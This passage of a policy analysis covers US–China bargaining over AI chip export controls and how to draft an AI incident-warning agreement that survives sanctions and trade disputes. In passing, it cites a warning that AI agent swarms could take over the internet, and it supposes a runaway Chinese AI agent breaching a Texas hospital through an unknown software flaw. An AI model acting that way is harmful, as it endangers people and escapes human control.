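A president can promise licences that Congress later blocks, much as Congress stopped Nixon from giving the Soviet Union the normal tariffs he had promised. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that a House committee approved in January 2026, would give each chamber 30 days to review a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary. It would also require officials to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200. In November, lawmakers were still considering a power to block individual licences.

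The political mood is against easing chip export controls. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China has given supporters of stricter controls a new argument. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. Beijing also has reason to doubt the president's promises, because his administration began allowing H200 sales in December 2025 and then cut off most rented access to better chips less than a year later.

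Suppose Washington promises China 100,000 chips a year for five years in return for inspections of all its large data centres. If Congress blocks the licences after the first year, China will have received only a fifth of the chips, but American inspectors will already know where its computing power is. If Washington delivers all 500,000 chips at the start, China can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Smaller and more frequent exchanges would reduce the risk for both countries, but they would give Congress more chances to intervene.

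### What Washington has already traded

The United States has already been relaxing parts of the controls in exchange for money and calmer trade relations. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) reports that in August 2025 it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Under the decision to allow H200 sales, the US Treasury receives a 25 percent charge on each shipment. The Carnegie Endowment saw no concession from China in return, and noted that Trump had won his trade truce six weeks earlier without offering the chips.

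Trade pressure also affects new controls. A researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily (*Researcher*, 2025) thought the administration was avoiding new restrictions on chipmaking equipment because it feared spoiling a trade deal. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by NDTV, says Washington must "tread carefully" because China can restrict rare earths, and adds that American data centres use many Chinese components.

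These trades use up concessions. And if Beijing can win relief by releasing minerals or buying soybeans, it has no reason to agree to inspections, which would expose much more. The trades also make it harder for American officials to insist that the controls are purely a security policy.

Washington can still offer China more, including chipmaking equipment and chips better than the H200. It could also restore the rented access that the November rule took away. But Washington did not announce any safety commitment that China could make to get the rule lifted. Goldstein and Salib's strategy needs such a demand, because without one, the other side has nothing to agree to.

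### Which agreement should come first?

A modest agreement is easier to reach. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, suggests starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. McGuire told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue could also build confidence. The two countries would learn who answers a warning and whether the answers are honest. But neither would lose much by leaving the agreement.

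If one deal covered both chip access and inspections, each side would have more to lose by breaking it. China could lose its chip supply if it blocked inspectors, and the United States could lose the inspections if it stopped the chips. This is the shared enforcement described earlier, and it is just as vulnerable to trade disputes. Both governments would also need monitoring methods that researchers have not finished developing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up that research while extending its lead to gain bargaining power.

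Starting small therefore seems better, provided that Washington does not trade away the larger concessions for minerals or farm sales in the meantime. The strongest reason to try for a package sooner is that time may be short. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. If he is right, a cautious first agreement might leave no time for a second. Delay could also weaken the American offer as Chinese factories improve, although McGuire expects tighter controls to strengthen it.

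| Policy | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep controls out of the talks | China shares incident warnings after new chip restrictions, or proposes limits as the gap widens | China suspends the AI talks over chips, or closes the gap despite strict enforcement |
| Trade relief for limits or inspection | Beijing names the relief it wants and the inspections it would accept | Beijing refuses better chips offered without conditions, or Congress blocks the promised licences |
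| Lift controls before seeking limits | China accepts a limit it had refused, soon after Washington eases controls | Washington eases controls substantially and China offers nothing new on safety |

DeepSeek's V5 should provide some of this evidence. If it matches the best American models after training mainly on Huawei chips, relief from the controls will be worth less to Beijing. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia chips, Washington will have more to bargain with.

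## How can an agreement be written to withstand sanctions and trade disputes?

The United States and China can write an AI agreement so that chip controls do not disrupt it by accident, whatever they decide about the controls themselves. The main tools are exceptions for the people, equipment and messages the agreement needs, and rules that slow withdrawal. These provisions can keep a bank or a licensing office from interrupting an agreement that both governments want to keep, though no wording can stop a government that wants to suspend an agreement.

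### Exceptions in export and sanctions rules

An agreement that has to work in an emergency needs a general licence, which covers anyone who meets its conditions, with no application. American export rules call this a "licence exception". A company that needs a specific licence has to apply and wait.

The US federal regulation *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (eCFR) contains several exceptions for international agreements. Suppliers may send equipment to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo for nuclear inspections. The agency may then take the equipment to any country, as long as it keeps control of the equipment and returns it when it is no longer needed. These conditions address the usual objection to carve-outs, that someone will use them to divert goods.

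The exception for chemical weapons inspectors also covers technology that they learn about through "visual inspection" or "oral communication". Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, so without the exception, an engineer who answered an inspector's question might break the law.

Copying these rules would not be enough for AI. The IAEA exception leaves out many encryption products and the most sensitive technology, and AI inspectors might need both. The International Space Station exception allows urgent shipments of certain spacecraft parts to launch sites in France, Japan, Kazakhstan and Russia, but not to anyone on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. If Washington added a launch company to that list, the exception would no longer cover shipments to the company, even if the station still needed the parts.

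A broader exception covers programmes that the US government runs with foreign governments. Private suppliers can use it once the agreement is in force or the arrangement is operating, if they have a government contract and written permission from the head of the responsible agency. The exception might cover equipment for an AI channel, but it is a regulation and cannot override a law passed by Congress. Since 2011, for example, spending laws have barred the White House science office from most direct cooperation with China, so that office would be a poor choice to run the channel.

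### Protecting the operator from blacklists

The Entity List could also disrupt an agreement by cutting off the organization that carries it out. China complained that listing its police forensic institute had this effect. In March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list. The academy's annual conference had brought Chinese and foreign researchers together to discuss AI safety.

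An exemption can survive a blacklisting, as Huawei's case shows. After blacklisting the company in May 2019, Washington issued a temporary general licence so that customers could keep their networks running. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended that licence but permanently kept the part that let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, as part of research needed to keep existing networks safe. Companies had argued that unrepaired Huawei phones and equipment would endanger American users too.

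This exemption is close to what an AI incident channel needs, because it let engineers warn Huawei about flaws even though the US government called the company a continuing threat to national security. But it covered only flaws in items that Huawei owned or controlled, so it would not have covered a warning about another company's AI model.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued a wider exemption for work on technical standards, to keep export controls "and associated compliance concerns" from hindering American companies that take part. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024), the exemption covers certain technology and software released for that work to any party on the Entity List. Shared protocols for testing AI might qualify if the two countries developed them in a standards organization.

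Officials should write the exemption for a channel before it opens. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change an entry. If the committee added the channel's operator to the list, a single department could then block an exemption for the channel.

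The exemption should also cover the operator's owners. Under a rule that Washington suspended in the trade truce, export restrictions on blacklisted firms also apply to any company in which those firms' combined stake is at least half. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 20 percent by another, which would face the restrictions without appearing on the government's screening list. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security can reinstate the rule without further notice. A Chinese testing institute could then lose access to American equipment because of who owns it, without anyone having made a decision about the institute itself.

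China needs to make a matching exemption because it has its own lists of American companies. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that in November China extended by two months its suspension of measures against 16 companies on one list and 11 on another. Chinese exporters must still apply for permission to sell dual-use goods to the 16, which would be too slow during an emergency.

### Visas, flights and payments

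The Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspectors' travel in unusual detail. Within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, each country must give them "multiple entry/exit and/or transit visas" valid for at least two years, so they don't have to request new ones in the middle of a diplomatic crisis. Each country must also provide a standing clearance number for inspection aircraft. New START's inspectors faced an additional problem in 2022 because countries outside the treaty had closed their airspace. A new agreement could require each side to get clearances from transit countries in advance and name an alternative route.

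Payments are harder to protect because private banks can refuse them even when they are legal. The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran provided for a financial channel, mainly for food and medicine, that Iran could also use to pay what it owed the United Nations. An AI agreement could avoid most of this trouble if each government paid its own costs and deposited a reserve in the other country for inspectors' expenses.

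### Notice, duration and escape

Many arms treaties allow a party to leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires those events to be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which appears to exclude a tariff dispute. But each party judges for itself whether events meet this test, so it could describe the dispute as a security threat.

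A notice period gives the other side time to respond. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later, North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served 89 days of notice in 1993.

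A rule requiring notice of withdrawal also doesn't help if a party stops performing its duties without withdrawing, as Russia did under New START and India did under the Indus Waters Treaty. The rule should therefore require notice before any interruption, with warnings and inspections continuing until the notice period ends.

Governments can also limit how long an agreement lasts. The United States and China have renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement roughly every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 while they argued over its terms. They renewed it on 13 December, less than two weeks after new American chip controls and China's mineral ban, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. The expiry date let them drop what had become too sensitive and keep the rest, but it also left them without an agreement for more than three months.

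#### What Koremenos found

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states were more likely to choose a fixed duration when they were uncertain how the costs and benefits of cooperation would change. Uncertainty also helped explain their use of escape clauses, which let a party temporarily set aside some duties without leaving the agreement.

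A fixed duration helps with lasting changes, because the parties can renegotiate when the term ends, while an escape clause helps with a temporary shock. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a fixed duration. West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work, so the negotiators settled on a term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

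Her results support a fixed duration for AI agreements, since neither government knows what the technology will be able to do in five years. But she studied how states design agreements, so the pattern does not prove that these clauses make agreements last longer. Her sample also consists of registered legal agreements, but governments often set up crisis channels through less formal documents.

An escape clause needs limits, such as a cap on the number of sites and days it can exempt. Such a cap would have made Russia's blanket exemption under New START much harder to defend. An AI agreement should also not expire on the same day as a trade truce, because negotiators could then easily trade one renewal for the other.

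### Other disputes and legal form

Unless the agreement rules it out, international law may permit retaliation across agreements. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state harmed by a breach of one obligation may, within limits, suspend a different obligation it owes to the state responsible. The parties to an AI agreement could give up that right with a sentence such as, "Neither party shall suspend its duties under this agreement because of a dispute outside its subject matter." A standing commission of technical officials would need similar protection. The Indus commissioners, for example, could not settle anything once they lost permission to meet. The agreement could fix the commission's meeting dates in advance and let its members meet by video.

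The legal form determines who can undo these promises:

- A president can make an **executive agreement** quickly, without a vote in Congress, but the next president can usually end it just as easily.
- A **treaty** needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Even then, presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty in 2002.
- A **statute** lasts until Congress changes it, and it can order officials to grant an exemption. But it can also impose conditions that a president cannot remove, as Jackson–Vanik did.

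An incident channel could start as an executive agreement, with a short statute to protect its exemptions. The existing US–China commitments are less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding on military AI. But CBS News reports that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis.

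### Designing the AI incident channel

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would carry prompt warnings of serious incidents, so an agreement would have to define both "prompt" and "serious". In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar executive agreement, with no end date, to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

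An AI version might contain these terms:

1. Each government sends a first warning within six hours of learning that an AI system has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm in the other country. It does so even if it does not yet know the cause.
2. The warning gives the time, the systems affected, how the problem is spreading, how to block it and whom to call. It does not include model weights, training methods or lists of chips.
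3. Before the channel opens, each government issues a standing permission under its export, sanctions and data laws. The permission covers the messages, equipment and emergency software that the channel needs, even if either side later blacklists an operator or its owners.
4. Each side names a technical operator and a government office that can replace it within an hour.
5. Neither side uses a warning as its only evidence for blacklisting a company.
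6. Technical staff test the line every day and meet twice a year, whatever the state of other talks.
7. The agreement lasts five years and renews automatically unless a party objects. Suspension or withdrawal requires six months' notice, and warnings continue during that time.

The fifth term would probably be the hardest for Washington to accept, because it would protect some companies that had broken export rules. But it would give those companies less reason to hide accidents, and investigators could still act on evidence they found independently.

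#### If Washington blacklists the operator

Suppose a testing institute in Shanghai runs the Chinese end of the channel and the United States adds it to the Entity List. An American official could probably still telephone the institute to describe an attack, because the licence requirement applies to goods, software and technology. But sending it a replacement encryption device or a program that detects the runaway AI agent could require a licence. For Huawei, the bureau reviewed applications with a presumption of denial and allowed no licence exceptions. American companies might also stop talking to the institute because their lawyers are unsure what counts as technology.

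The standing permission would let the equipment and software through and make clear to lawyers what was legal. If the institute still could not work, the Chinese government office would take over. The permission should name both operators so that American officials could deal with that office too.

#### If Chinese data rules block a report

Suppose the Chinese AI agent in the earlier example got into the Texas hospital through an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker, so the agent's developer could tell the software maker but not the hospital or the US government. If its records contained what Chinese regulators class as "important data", sending them abroad could require a security assessment. The regulator has 45 working days to complete one after accepting the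 application.

To avoid that delay, the company would report to its own government, which would send a short warning on a form that Chinese data regulators had approved in advance. The warning could list the connections for the hospital to block and leave out any explanation of the flaw. Officials could send detailed records later, after removing personal and secret information. The American recipient should not be a law enforcement agency, because China's Data Security Law separately requires approval before anyone gives such an agency data stored in China. American reports need the same preparation, because the United States has restricted transfers of bulk personal data to China since 2025.

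### Which failures could drafting have prevented?

| Failure | Could better drafting have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Disruption of food and medicine payments to Iran, 2019–2020 | Largely. The exceptions could have covered the central bank whatever the reason for blacklisting it |
| European banks' refusal to serve Iran after 2016 | Partly. Clearer protection would have lowered the risk, but not the fear that a later president would remove it |
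| Refusal of New START inspections, August 2022 | Only the stated obstacle. Guaranteed routes would not have met Putin's demand over Ukraine |
| China's suspension of eight forms of cooperation, August 2022 | Probably not. A notice period might have delayed it, if China had respected the period |
| American withdrawal from the Iran deal, 2018 | No. Trump wanted to leave, and the promises in paragraphs 26 and 29 depended on the government's willingness to keep them |
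| India's suspension of the Indus treaty, 2025 | No. The treaty already gave neither country a right to leave alone |

Drafting worked best where officials would otherwise have caused damage that they did not want, as with Norway's port exemption for fishing vessels.

Careful wording can also make a deliberate suspension harder to disguise. If New START had guaranteed flight routes, Russia could not so easily have blamed closed airspace for its decision to stop inspections. That might matter to other countries, or to officials in Moscow who wanted to keep the treaty, but the Indus case suggests that a determined government can bear the embarrassment.

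An incident channel is especially easy to abandon without being noticed. Other parties can see when a government refuses inspectors, but a government that stops sending warnings can claim that it has had no incidents. Daily tests would show that the line works, but not whether governments intend to report incidents on it.
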